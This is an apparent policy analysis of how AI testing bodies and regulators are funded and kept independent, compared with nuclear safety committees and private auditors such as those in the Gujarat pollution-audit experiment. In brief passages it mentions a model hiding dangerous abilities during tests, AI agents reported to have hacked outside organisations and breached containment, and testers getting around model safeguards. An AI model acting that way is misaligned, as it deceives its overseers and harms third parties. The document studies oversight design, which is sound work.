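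To keep companies from buying favor with their fees, the law should specify who pays and how to calculate each bill, so that the regulator never has to negotiate with a company about money. A formula is better than a fixed sum, which inflation would erode. The payments should go into a pooled fund, so that no tester's salary depends on the company whose model they are testing. New York's Department of Financial Services, which will oversee frontier developers under a state law that takes effect in January 2027, already covers its costs by charging the banks and insurers it supervises.

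A budget that lasts several years is the most useful rule for keeping a regulator from being starved of money. AISI has one, but DSIT called its figures "a guide" and kept the right to move money away from programmes that were not delivering the expected results. That is a sensible way to manage research spending, but it also means a minister could cut AISI's funding after an embarrassing report and call it a change of priorities. The government abolished DSIT nine months after publishing the plan. AISI has since done well, but a ministry's promise gives little security when the next government can close the ministry. A sum fixed in legislation would be harder to cut quietly.

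Even a permanent source of money does not help a regulator if its head refuses the money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates American lenders, draws its funds from the Federal Reserve without an annual vote in Congress. This protects it from a hostile legislature. But in February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, who was also the White House budget director, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau did not need its next payment. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, an American AI regulator would be just as vulnerable to a hostile leader, however it was funded.

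A regulator with legal powers is probably best funded by fees that are set by formula, paid into a pooled fund and available without an annual vote. This arrangement suits CAISI and AISI less well, because neither has licence holders to charge, and companies that now volunteer their models for testing might stop if they had to pay for it. A multi-year appropriation would suit both institutes better, unless testing becomes compulsory.

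### Gifts from developers

Developers already contribute to British public research on AI safety, though mostly outside the core budget of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers who study how to make advanced AI do what people intend. It began with £15 million and free cloud computing from Amazon Web Services, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). OpenAI later announced a $7.5 million grant in *Advancing independent research AI alignment*. The grant is worth £5.6 million, about a fifth of a fund that has grown to £27 million, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*. AISI also lists Microsoft and Anthropic among the backers.

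The Alignment Project has some of the protection of a pooled fund. Several governments, companies and charities contribute to it, and its first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries, so OpenAI isn't paying the people who test its models. But AISI created the fund, and AISI's reputation depends partly on its success. If OpenAI threatened to withdraw, AISI's leaders would have to consider the researchers who might lose their grants.

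The new AI Biosecurity Lab depends much more on developers. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the government is putting in £100 million, while OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing, model credits and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. If both companies give the full amount, they will supply two-thirds of the lab's declared resources.

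These gifts are less generous than the same amount in cash. Credits give the lab free use of the donor's model, which probably costs the donor less than their face value. The lab also cannot spend OpenAI's credits on a rival's model or on salaries. Its scientists may build their methods around two companies' products and find it expensive to switch later.

The lab will be an independent non-profit and will mainly use AI to detect diseases and develop treatments, so the gifts do not directly compromise any safety test. It is also hard to object to companies helping to prevent a pandemic. A conflict of interest would arise if the lab's scientists discovered that a donor's model made it much easier to create a dangerous virus, because they would then have to report a flaw in a product their own work relied on.

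Model access matters more than any of these gifts, although it appears in no budget, because AISI and CAISI cannot test an unreleased model without it. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies now grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. A developer that resented a harsh report could give the testers four days with the next model instead of four weeks, or withhold the version without safeguards, and blame a tight schedule.

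No developer appears to have cut off AISI's or CAISI's access as punishment for unwelcome results. AISI has found ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's models, which suggests that testers can produce such results. But the absence of punishment is only weak evidence that the threat of losing access has no effect, because a tester that softened its reports to keep its access would not be cut off either.

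Nguyen and colleagues want any agreement between companies and a proposed industry-funded standards body to combine several years of funding with access to models, including those used only internally, so that a company cannot quietly withdraw either. This would clearly improve on access granted one release at a time, but a company could still refuse to sign or renew. The EU's legal power to obtain access, which WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes, does not depend on a company's agreement.

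A legal right of access would also cost taxpayers very little. The main drawback is that companies might do only what the law requires. A developer's engineers can now help AISI set up a test or explain a strange result, but a company that receives a legal demand may send its lawyers instead. A government could reduce this risk by keeping the voluntary agreements and using the legal power only when a company refuses or stalls.

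## Public bodies of independent experts

A legal right to see a company's models is of little use to a regulator that cannot tell whether the company has tested them properly. Suppose a developer reports that its new model failed in all 500 attempts to help a novice grow a dangerous virus. The model may be harmless, or the company's testers may have asked clumsy questions or given it no tools. Someone who can rerun the tests can find out. A regulator that neither employs such a person nor can call on one has to believe the company and will usually reach the same conclusion. It is then not independent in practice, even if its head has a fixed term and its budget is secure.

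Three non-profit groups made a similar complaint about the AI Act in an open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). They argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to check those claims, including reported computing power and test results.

Countries with nuclear power have three ways to check an operator's analysis:

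- In-house staff: the regulator employs engineers who can redo the operator's calculations.
- A technical support organization (TSO): a separate expert body does safety analysis for the regulator but does not decide on licences.
- A standing review committee: senior outside experts, usually part-time, look over the regulator's work before it decides.

A country can combine several sources of expertise. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relies mainly on its own staff but also has a review committee. France long relied on a technical support organisation (TSO) and had standing groups of experts.

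In-house staff are the quickest to consult, but they have the same bosses as the decision-makers, and a government can cut their jobs. The NRC has lost staff just as, according to GAO, it expects a big increase in applications for advanced reactors. A TSO or a committee gives the public a second group of experts who can object when in-house staff are too few or too frightened to.

### The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards

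The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) got its legal powers because the Atomic Energy Commission once kept its experts' doubts secret (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing*, 2026). In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a new type of reactor in Michigan. The committee, then an internal panel, warned that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. The Commission voted three to one to allow construction anyway.

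The dissenting commissioner, Thomas Murray, told Congress about the warning. The Commission then refused to give the report to Michigan's governor, and offered it to the congressional committee overseeing atomic energy only on condition of secrecy. In 1957 Congress responded by writing the ACRS into law. The law required the ACRS to review every application for a commercial reactor and made its reports public unless they contained classified information. The Commission had objected that experts would be less candid in public. Congressional staff thought it unreasonable to assume that experts would change their findings just because others would read them.

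A review now works roughly like this:

1. NRC staff draft a safety evaluation of the reactor.
2. A subcommittee of the ACRS questions the staff and the applicant. This may take four hours for a simple site permit or dozens of hours for a new design.
3. The full committee, which meets about ten times a year, discusses the case and publishes a report to the commissioners.
4. If the report recommends changes, the staff publish a reply saying what they will change, or why they disagree.
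5. The commissioners settle any remaining disagreement.

The committee can have up to 15 members and had 12 in fiscal year 2023. They work no more than 130 days a year, and the NRC paid them an average of about $70,000 each. The equivalent of 23 full-time federal staff supported them. The committee cost $5.4 million that year, about half of CAISI's current budget.

Over four recent years, 55 percent of the committee's meetings were fully open, 38 percent had a closed part to protect company secrets, and 7 percent were fully closed. In September 2025 the committee met to discuss restarting Palisades, a shut-down plant in Michigan with cracks in its steam generator tubes. Worried residents called in. The committee supported the restart plan, advised NRC staff on the cracking, and said it would keep monitoring the plant.

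There is fairly good evidence that the committee has changed reactor designs. In 1959 it would not accept an unusual reactor at Piqua, Ohio, without a stronger containment system, and the applicant agreed to build one. In 2020 it judged NuScale's small reactor safe to build but listed several unresolved risks. When NuScale applied for approval of a more powerful version in 2022, the committee found that the company had changed the design to address those risks.

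The committee judged that the NRC had adopted or would adopt about 85 percent of its 2023 recommendations in full, and would adopt the rest in part. This might mean that the advice was persuasive, or that the committee rarely recommended anything the staff would dislike. The committee asked for action on only one of the six new reactor sites that the NRC has approved since 2000. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, calls the reviews lengthy and often redundant.

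The committee's reviews don't seem to take very long. For the eight projects that received combined construction and operating licences after 2000, an average of 2.5 months passed between the staff's evaluation and the committee's report, about 3 percent of the total licensing time. For Kairos's two recent test reactors, which the NRC licensed much faster, the share was 10 to 13 percent. These figures leave out the hours that staff and companies spend preparing for meetings, which nobody publishes. Meserve, a former NRC chairman, may also be more sympathetic to the committee than an applicant would be.

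### Who chooses what the committee reviews

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to reduce the personnel and functions of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards "to the minimum necessary" to meet the committee's statutory duties, and to focus the committee's licensing reviews on "truly novel or noteworthy" issues (White House, 2025). Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Government Executive (2025) that the reduction was counterintuitive because the committee had expanded to deal with new kinds of reactor.

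The NRC announced a rule in November 2026 that writes the advisory committee's narrower focus into the agency's regulations. The rule will take effect 75 days after publication unless the agency receives significant adverse comments, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports it. The order and the rule show the value of putting a duty in statute. The President could tell the NRC to cut the committee's work to the legal minimum, but that minimum still includes a report on every application to build or run a commercial reactor.

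Congress may now lower the minimum. The House passed the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act in November 2026, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairman Guthrie Applauds House Passage of Six Bills*. Under a discussion draft of the bill that Bowen and colleagues describe, the committee would review only the applications that the NRC referred to it. When House Republicans prepared to vote on a group of nuclear bills in July, Democrats warned that one of the bills could sideline independent safety experts (Portuondo 2026, *House Republicans tee up vote on nuclear bills*).

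Bowen and colleagues agree that some reviews are a poor use of experts' time. If a company wants to build a tenth copy of an approved reactor, the committee may have little to add. But they want the committee itself to decide when to decline a review, as the NRC proposed in 1975. This seems clearly better. It would save most of the same time, and commissioners under pressure to approve a reactor could not avoid an awkward report by not asking for one.

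The NRC may also be unable to show the committee drafts of new safety rules in time, because the committee's meetings must normally be open and the White House's review of draft rules restricts what agencies can share with the public. Lawmakers asked the NRC in September what part the committee had played in the agency's 27 rulemakings, in a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee.

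### France merges its experts with its regulator

Until the end of 2024, France split nuclear safety work between two bodies. The Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN) made the decisions and had about 500 staff. The Institut de radioprotection et de sûreté nucléaire (IRSN), its technical support organisation (TSO), provided the scientific expertise and had about 1,750.

Suppose the state utility asked to keep a reactor running through the winter with a cracked pipe. ASN could send the utility's calculations to IRSN, whose engineers would check them using the institute's own research and write an opinion. ASN would then decide. IRSN only had to estimate how likely the pipe was to fail, and did not have to answer to the minister if there were power cuts. ASN could reject the advice, but it would know that another public body had disagreed in writing. In 2024 IRSN gave ASN 399 pieces of work, including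 179 expert opinions, according to ASNR (2025), the authority that has since replaced both bodies.

The French government announced in February 2023 that it would abolish IRSN to streamline reviews while the country prepared to build new reactors. A law of May 2024 merged IRSN with ASN from 1 January 2025 to form an independent authority, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection (ASNR). ASNR was due to combine about 1,600 people from IRSN with 500 from ASN, according to a hearing at the Assemblée nationale.

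Supporters expect a single body to be faster, because the experts and the decision-makers no longer have to send each other formal requests. A single body also avoids the risk of two public bodies giving conflicting advice in an emergency. ASNR now has one emergency centre. According to its report on 2025, a single budget programme also gives Parliament a clearer view of what France spends on nuclear safety.

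The CGT, a French trade union confederation, objected that the people who assess a risk should not be controlled by those who must decide how to respond to it. It also argued that separate experts can discuss their findings directly with operators and the public. The four unions at ASN and IRSN warned that merging the two organisations would disrupt both and slow decisions. Lorino, an academic who studies French nuclear governance, asks whether the merger will undo twenty years of growing openness to the public and give cost and delay more weight against safety.

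The unions had members' jobs to protect, but their objection to putting experts under the decision-maker is sound. An engineer who thinks a reactor should close now works for the commissioners who would have to order the closure. Parliament tried to limit this problem by requiring ASNR to adopt internal rules that distinguish expert assessment from decision-making, and ASNR adopted them in January 2025, according to its *ASN Annual report 2024*. ASNR has also decided how it will publish expert opinions. These rules will help only if managers let the experts publish opinions that make a decision look bad.

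The French merger is a much smaller step backwards than the US Energy Department's return to safety regulation, because France did not put its regulator back under a ministry that promotes nuclear power. It is too early to know whether reviews have become faster or weaker since the merger.

### The EU's Scientific Panel

The AI Act created a Scientific Panel to advise the EU AI Office and national authorities. It resembles the ACRS more than IRSN, because its members are outside experts with other jobs. The Commission appointed 60 members in June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Most work at universities, according to the Commission. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of AI, chairs the panel. Its members include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

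*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules. Members serve two-year terms, which the European Commission can renew. They may not work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that might reasonably seem to compromise them, including relevant facts about close family, and the Commission publishes the declarations. It may dismiss a member who breaks the rules on independence or confidentiality.

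The panel's main power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model that may pose a large-scale risk. At least 31 of the 60 members must vote for an alert. The Office must then decide within two weeks whether to use its own powers or close the alert. An alert does not itself require any company to act.

However, the panel has no laboratory, no full-time researchers and no access of its own to models. The AI Office and the Commission's research service provide its secretariat. Members are paid for a task only if the Office requested it, so those who prepare an alert on their own initiative apparently do so for free. IRSN had well over a thousand employees whose job was to find such problems.

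These limits could make it hard to send an alert when one matters most. For example, a member might suspect that a new model hides dangerous abilities during tests, but only the developer's internal records could confirm it. To request the records, the member would first have to lead an official panel task on the subject and get the support of at least a third of the panel. The AI Office would then decide whether the request was necessary and proportionate. If it agreed and the Commission obtained the records, only the member leading the task and the assigned contributors could see them, so the other members would have to vote on an alert largely on trust.

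The Commission can also involve the panel more directly by appointing its members to evaluate a model on the Commission's behalf. But the Commission chooses when to do this and whom to appoint, so the panel cannot use this route to investigate something the Commission does not want investigated.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from its scientific panel for a year from August 2025, until it gained full investigative powers. The Commission appointed the panel only two months before that year ended.

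Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the panel's first work has concerned incidents in which AI agents made by OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations, and that the EU is investigating them. Members held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October, then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information, which asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment. The panel first met in person on 23 November, when it discussed what to work on. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* mentions no formal opinion or alert among the panel's work so far.

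That is a reasonable record for a panel less than six months old. The Office was already investigating the hacking incidents, so an alert about them might have added little. A better test will come when the panel notices a danger that the Office has missed or does not want to pursue.

### Five bodies compared

ACRS, IRSN and the EU panel were set up to advise a regulator. AISI and CAISI do some of the same work, though they were not set up to advise one.

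| Body | Duty to consult it | Own testing capacity | Access to designs or models | Right to publish | Protection of members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACRS | Yes, on every commercial reactor application | None; it reviews other people's analysis | Through the NRC, which can require information | Yes, by law, except for classified material | Four-year terms, but the NRC appoints members |
| IRSN (until 2025) | ASN consulted it routinely | Large, with its own researchers | Through ASN's legal powers | It published opinions | A separate public body, but the government chose its head |
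| EU Scientific Panel | No general duty, but the AI Office must decide on alerts | None | Only if the AI Office or Commission agrees | The Commission publishes opinions, except for secrets | Two-year renewable terms; dismissal for breaking the rules |
| AISI | None | Large for an AI body | Voluntary | No legal right | No fixed terms for its leaders |
| CAISI | None | Small | Voluntary, except for models anyone can download | No legal right | No fixed term for its director |

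The ACRS shows that advisers can have influence without a laboratory if the law requires the regulator to hear their advice and lets the public read it. But it reviews the work of a large NRC staff who have already checked the company's analysis. The EU panel reviews the work of the much smaller AI Office, in a field where the tests are newer and less reliable, so it needs its own testers or a bigger AI Office more than the ACRS needs a laboratory.

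AISI can test models, but officials don't have to ask for its opinion or explain why they ignore it.

### Could AISI or CAISI support a separate regulator?

Britain could address this by making AISI the technical support organisation (TSO) of a new AI regulator. AISI would test models and publish its opinion. The regulator would have the power to demand access to models and restrict them. It would have to consult AISI before deciding on the most capable models, and publish its reasons if it disagreed. For example, if AISI found that a model could help a beginner attack a water company, the regulator might order the developer to fix it before release, or it might decide that the water company could easily block the attack. Either way, the public could see that AISI had judged the danger and the regulator had decided how to respond.

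This design would answer much of the Tony Blair Institute's argument that regulatory powers would damage AISI's reputation as a trusted technical body. AISI would never fine a company or block a product, so it could keep doing research, and companies could still discuss an odd result with its engineers without also negotiating over a penalty.

But developers would know that a bad result could lead to an order, and some would become more guarded. AISI already advises Ofcom, apparently without losing access to models, but Ofcom cannot stop a developer from releasing one. A TSO should therefore rely on the regulator's legal right of access and treat companies' goodwill as a bonus. Parliament is at least considering compulsory testing. In September 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed it among possible questions for Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and invited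 AISI to appear.

AISI would need to change in two ways. First, it would have to leave ministers' control. Otherwise, a formally independent regulator would depend on tests run by the prime minister's own ministry. Second, it would have to separate advising developers from assessing their safeguards. AISI now helps developers find weaknesses before launch. If the same team suggested a safeguard and later assessed it for the regulator, it would be judging its own advice. Different teams could do the two jobs, though that would be difficult with so few experts, some of whom come from the companies.

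CAISI is currently a less promising TSO. Its budget is tiny, its leadership keeps changing, and its official mission is to be industry's main contact in government. But it has easier access to classified information than a new regulator would. Congress could keep CAISI as a technical arm for classified tests and add a small public committee modeled on the ACRS. The committee would cost only about $5 million a year. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, it would also be easier to protect than a regulator because it would only give advice. Private verification organizations could also do some of the testing, but they would have their own conflicts of interest.

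An AI committee could not copy the ACRS's schedule. A review of two or three months is short for a reactor that takes years to license, but a developer may release several models a year. A committee that met ten times a year would do better to review the tests: which dangers they cover, how hard testers try to break a model's safeguards, and what result should worry a regulator. It could then examine individual models only when the TSO found something new or disagreed with the developer.

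Speed is also the best argument for following France and putting AISI's testers inside the regulator. If a model is due out in three weeks, several days of formal letters between two bodies could use up much of the time for testing. But the French merger joined two experienced organisations, while a new British regulator would begin with few experts. It could start by using AISI as its TSO, so that the two wouldn't compete for scarce researchers. The regulator would still need a few good testers of its own, because without them it would have to accept AISI's conclusions as uncritically as it might once have accepted a developer's.

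## Private auditors and industry-funded bodies

A government can have independent experts check AI developers without employing the experts itself. It can require developers to hire private auditing firms, and then check that the firms do honest work. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, some supporters of this approach have argued that private auditors should replace the independent agency.

### The case for private verification

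Freedman, in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, makes the boldest version of this case. Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or accredits to assess AI developers. The reasoning comes to this:

1. Congress can no longer protect federal regulators from the President.
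2. Overseeing AI involves measuring what a model can do and deciding what to do about it, and different bodies can do these two jobs.
3. Private bodies can do the measuring.
4. Private bodies can stay independent of the companies they measure.
5. So private bodies should do the measuring, and elected officials should make the decisions.

Like MacCarthy, Freedman thinks independent agencies were never very independent. Under Freedman's plan, accredited private testers would apply risk thresholds set by Congress or in regulations and report their results to CAISI. The government would keep the power to fine companies and stop releases. If a President ignored a worrying result, Congress, the states or the public could still act on it.

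In *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, Wilf-Townsend (2026), who teaches law at Georgetown, takes the more cautious view that private auditors could be a partial buffer between the White House and AI companies. Two events in 2026 persuaded him that a buffer is needed. In February, the Defense Secretary declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused certain contract terms, and a federal court blocked the move. In June, the Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, which in practice forced the company to withdraw them. Anthropic said the government did not explain the security concern in the order. The government would not disclose its evidence, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in denying the concern. An independent auditor who had already tested the models could have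 helped the public judge who was right.

The first two premises fit together less well than they seem to. If measuring is separate from deciding, Congress could probably still protect the head of a public institute that only measures, so the second premise helps a public testing institute about as much as it helps private testers. If the two are not separate, a private tester whose result blocks a product is using government power. Wilf-Townsend notes signs that the Supreme Court may revive the private nondelegation doctrine, which limits how far Congress can hand such power to private parties.

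The third premise is fairly well supported, since non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research already test models for developers, and private bodies can pay more than the civil service and change their methods faster. The fourth premise is the weakest because the developer is usually the auditor's customer.

### How an IVO would work

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, give the most detailed account of a system of licensed private regulators. Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University and Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies that the system would cover. Their scheme has five steps:

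1. The government sets a goal, such as high confidence that a model will not help terrorists make a biological weapon.
2. An expert group in government licenses private bodies whose methods can meet the goal.
3. Each developer must hire one of these bodies. It chooses which one, pays the fee, and may switch to another.
4. The private body tests the developer's models and sets requirements. The government may also authorise it to collect fines.
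5. The government checks the results and can suspend or revoke the licence of a body that falls short.

Hadfield and Clark want private regulators to compete on cost and efficiency, and expect the threat of losing a licence to stop them from competing on leniency. The threat works only if the government can tell good testing from bad and is willing to put a private regulator out of business. They admit that their model cannot make up for a government that doesn't want to regulate.

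American states have started to write parts of this into law. Connecticut and Virginia have passed bills on IVOs, according to Freedman. A version of the Virginia bill published by the Virginia General Assembly (2026) would have the state's information technology agency license IVOs, which would have to disclose their funding sources and check that their boards are independent enough of the AI industry. GovBuddy's *SB 813* describes a California bill that would give a state agency until January 2028 to begin selecting and regulating IVOs. A U.S. House discussion draft released in June 2026 would also require IVOs to hold a licence, according to Digital Policy Alert's *House of Representatives members released discussion draft*.

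Under a bill in the Ohio Legislature, the state's attorney general would license IVOs and could revoke their licences. If a model that an IVO had verified injured someone, a court would presume that the developer was not liable, and the victim would have to rebut that presumption. This gives developers a strong incentive to volunteer for verification, but also to choose the most lenient IVO, because a lenient certificate would protect them in court as much as a strict one.

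The official who licenses the auditors is another weak point. Suppose CAISI accredited IVOs, and one of them reported that a model made by a company close to the President was dangerous. The President couldn't dismiss the IVO's director but could dismiss CAISI's, whose successor could review the IVO's accreditation. Wilf-Townsend proposes reducing this risk with long licences that the government could end only through a formal process. This would help because withdrawing a licence is slower and more visible than a phone call to an agency head. But an administration can also ignore the auditors. A commenter on Freedman's article pointed out that the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic over a single reported way around a model's safeguards, and would not have waited for IVOs to agree.

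The small number of developers is another problem. Hadfield and Clark imagine a government overseeing five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand companies, and warn that competition may fail where only two or three companies build a type of AI. If five IVOs shared six frontier developers, four would have only one client. An IVO that angered its only client could lose all its income, while the client could choose among four other IVOs. A public regulator funded by six developers can at least rely on a law that requires them to keep paying.

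### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether auditors tell the truth about their customers comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. In 1996 Gujarat began requiring its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution.

The rules included safeguards. The state pollution regulator had to recertify each audit team every two years and could decertify an auditor for false reports. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would typically have cost around 40,000 rupees to do properly. Some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements they reported.

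Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put about half of the plants under new rules for two years, and left the rest under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
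- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched these checks more closely earned more.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also checked plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare how honest the audits were in both groups.

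| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Random auditor, paid from a pool |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' soot and dust readings that fell just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' soot and dust readings that fell just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust, while the engineers found that 59 percent did. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported more honestly where the new rules applied. This is strong evidence that the incentives changed the auditors' behavior rather than simply attracting more honest firms.

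About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28 percent fall. The worst polluters made most of the cuts, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. In the year before the study, it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants. Honest audits probably would have reduced pollution much less without a regulator willing to act on them.

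Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. They also think some of the changes would do little alone. For example, a pooled fee would not stop a plant from picking a lenient auditor if it could still choose. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. Its software now picks the auditor, and the plant pays a fixed price.

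The findings count against the fourth premise as most IVO plans are now designed. Freedman writes that an IVO which loses its independence will lose its accreditation, but Gujarat's auditors faced the same threat and misreported anyway. Their old system was close to what Hadfield and Clark propose, with a public body certifying private firms that customers choose and pay. Hadfield and Clark would add stronger government checks on results, which Gujarat lacked, and their system would have to rely mainly on those checks to prevent misreporting.

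Repeating the experiment's success would be easier in AI in one respect, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model for a second team to test, while a factory can burn cleaner fuel on the day of an inspection. It would be harder in another, because results depend more on the tester's skill. The engineers in Gujarat could use the same equipment as the auditors and expect a similar number, but two honest AI testers may get very different results because one is better at getting around a model's safeguards. If a public tester found a danger that an auditor had missed, it would be hard to tell whether the auditor was dishonest, careless or just less skilled, so a bonus for accuracy would be harder to design.

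The small number of developers also makes spot checks of whole audits less effective. A random 20 percent check has an 89 percent chance of catching at least one of ten invented readings. But if a government rechecked 20 percent of six yearly AI audits, it would recheck about one a year, and a dishonest auditor with one client might go five years without being checked. AISI or CAISI would do better to rerun a random fifth of the tests in every audit.

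### Which audits need a public body

Some kinds of audit suit private firms better than others. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared who does the auditing in nine mostly American settings, including aircraft safety, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, medical software, radio devices and companies' annual reports. (The lead author is Merlin Stein of Oxford, not the Adam Stein who writes about the NRC.)

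Public bodies did more of the auditing where an accident could badly hurt outsiders, where risks were uncertain, and where auditors needed sensitive information. They also did more where a few companies dominated the market, since a government can inspect a few large firms more easily than thousands of small ones. For instance, government inspectors check cybersecurity at nuclear plants, but private firms do most testing of radio devices, which are numerous and rarely dangerous.

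From these cases Stein and colleagues derive three steps for choosing an auditor:

1. Ask how critical the audit is, given the possible harm, the uncertainty, the cost of checking and the sensitivity of the information.
2. Ask who has, or could efficiently build, the skills, staff and access to do it.
3. Choose the kind of auditor that fits both answers.

For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues would leave most checks of a company's management and security to private auditors under public oversight. They would also let private firms run standard tests that only require asking a model questions and scoring its answers. They want public bodies to be directly involved in tests for the most serious dangers, especially tests that require access to a model's inner workings or to secret knowledge about weapons. They estimate that this would take hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction as large as the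 United States or the EU.

The study describes who audits in each industry, but doesn't measure whether the audits work. It assumes that arrangements that fit an industry's conditions tend to be effective, although industries often get their auditors through lobbying or historical accident. The staffing estimate is also rough, because it assumed an American industry worth $25 billion, and the industry has since grown enormously. Still, the division of labor is sensible, because private firms get the work that a public body can most easily recheck, and fewer people hold the most dangerous knowledge.

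### The Illinois law and the White House accord

Illinois has chosen the kind of audit that Stein and colleagues think private firms can carry out. In July 2026 it became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the requirement from January 2028 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

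The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, but can require the auditor to read them on site without taking notes or copies. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describes any serious departures, and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report with sensitive parts removed.

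These rules stop a developer from paying for a good result directly, but not from hiring a friendlier firm the following year, which was a central problem in Gujarat. The Act does not provide for licensing auditors, assigning them at random or having the state repeat their checks. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. The Act exempts full reports held by officials from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected that officials would sometimes obtain one. But an attorney general who suspected that an auditor had covered up problems might have to overcome the developer's resistance to get the evidence.

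The audit is also narrow, mainly checking whether a company has followed the law and its own published safety framework. A developer that complied with the law and followed a weak framework could pass, even if its model was dangerous. The law requires the framework to cover certain subjects, such as how the company decides that a model could cause a catastrophe, but lets the company choose the thresholds.

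In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of qualified auditors at first, because financial auditors often lack expertise in AI safety and AI researchers often lack auditing experience or enough independence from developers. A shortage could give auditors some protection, since a developer that dismissed one would struggle to find a replacement. It could also lead developers to hire firms that barely understand the work.

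Federal arrangements are weaker. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls, and have an independent board committee oversee all three. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

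The companies have since agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX are to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and aim to hold board committee meetings on compliance by 31 January 2027. The agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could keep its promise to hire them just by signing a contract by 31 December.

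| Arrangement | Who approves auditors | Who chooses one | Who pays | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private regulators in Hadfield and Clark | Government, by licence | The developer | The developer | Government can audit the results |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Nobody | The developer | The developer | The developer in full; the state and the public with parts removed |
| White House accord | Nobody | The developer | The developer | A committee of the developer's board |
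| Gujarat before the reform | The pollution regulator | The plant | The plant | The plant and the regulator |
| Gujarat since 2015 | The pollution regulator | Software, at random | The plant, at a fixed price | The plant and the regulator |

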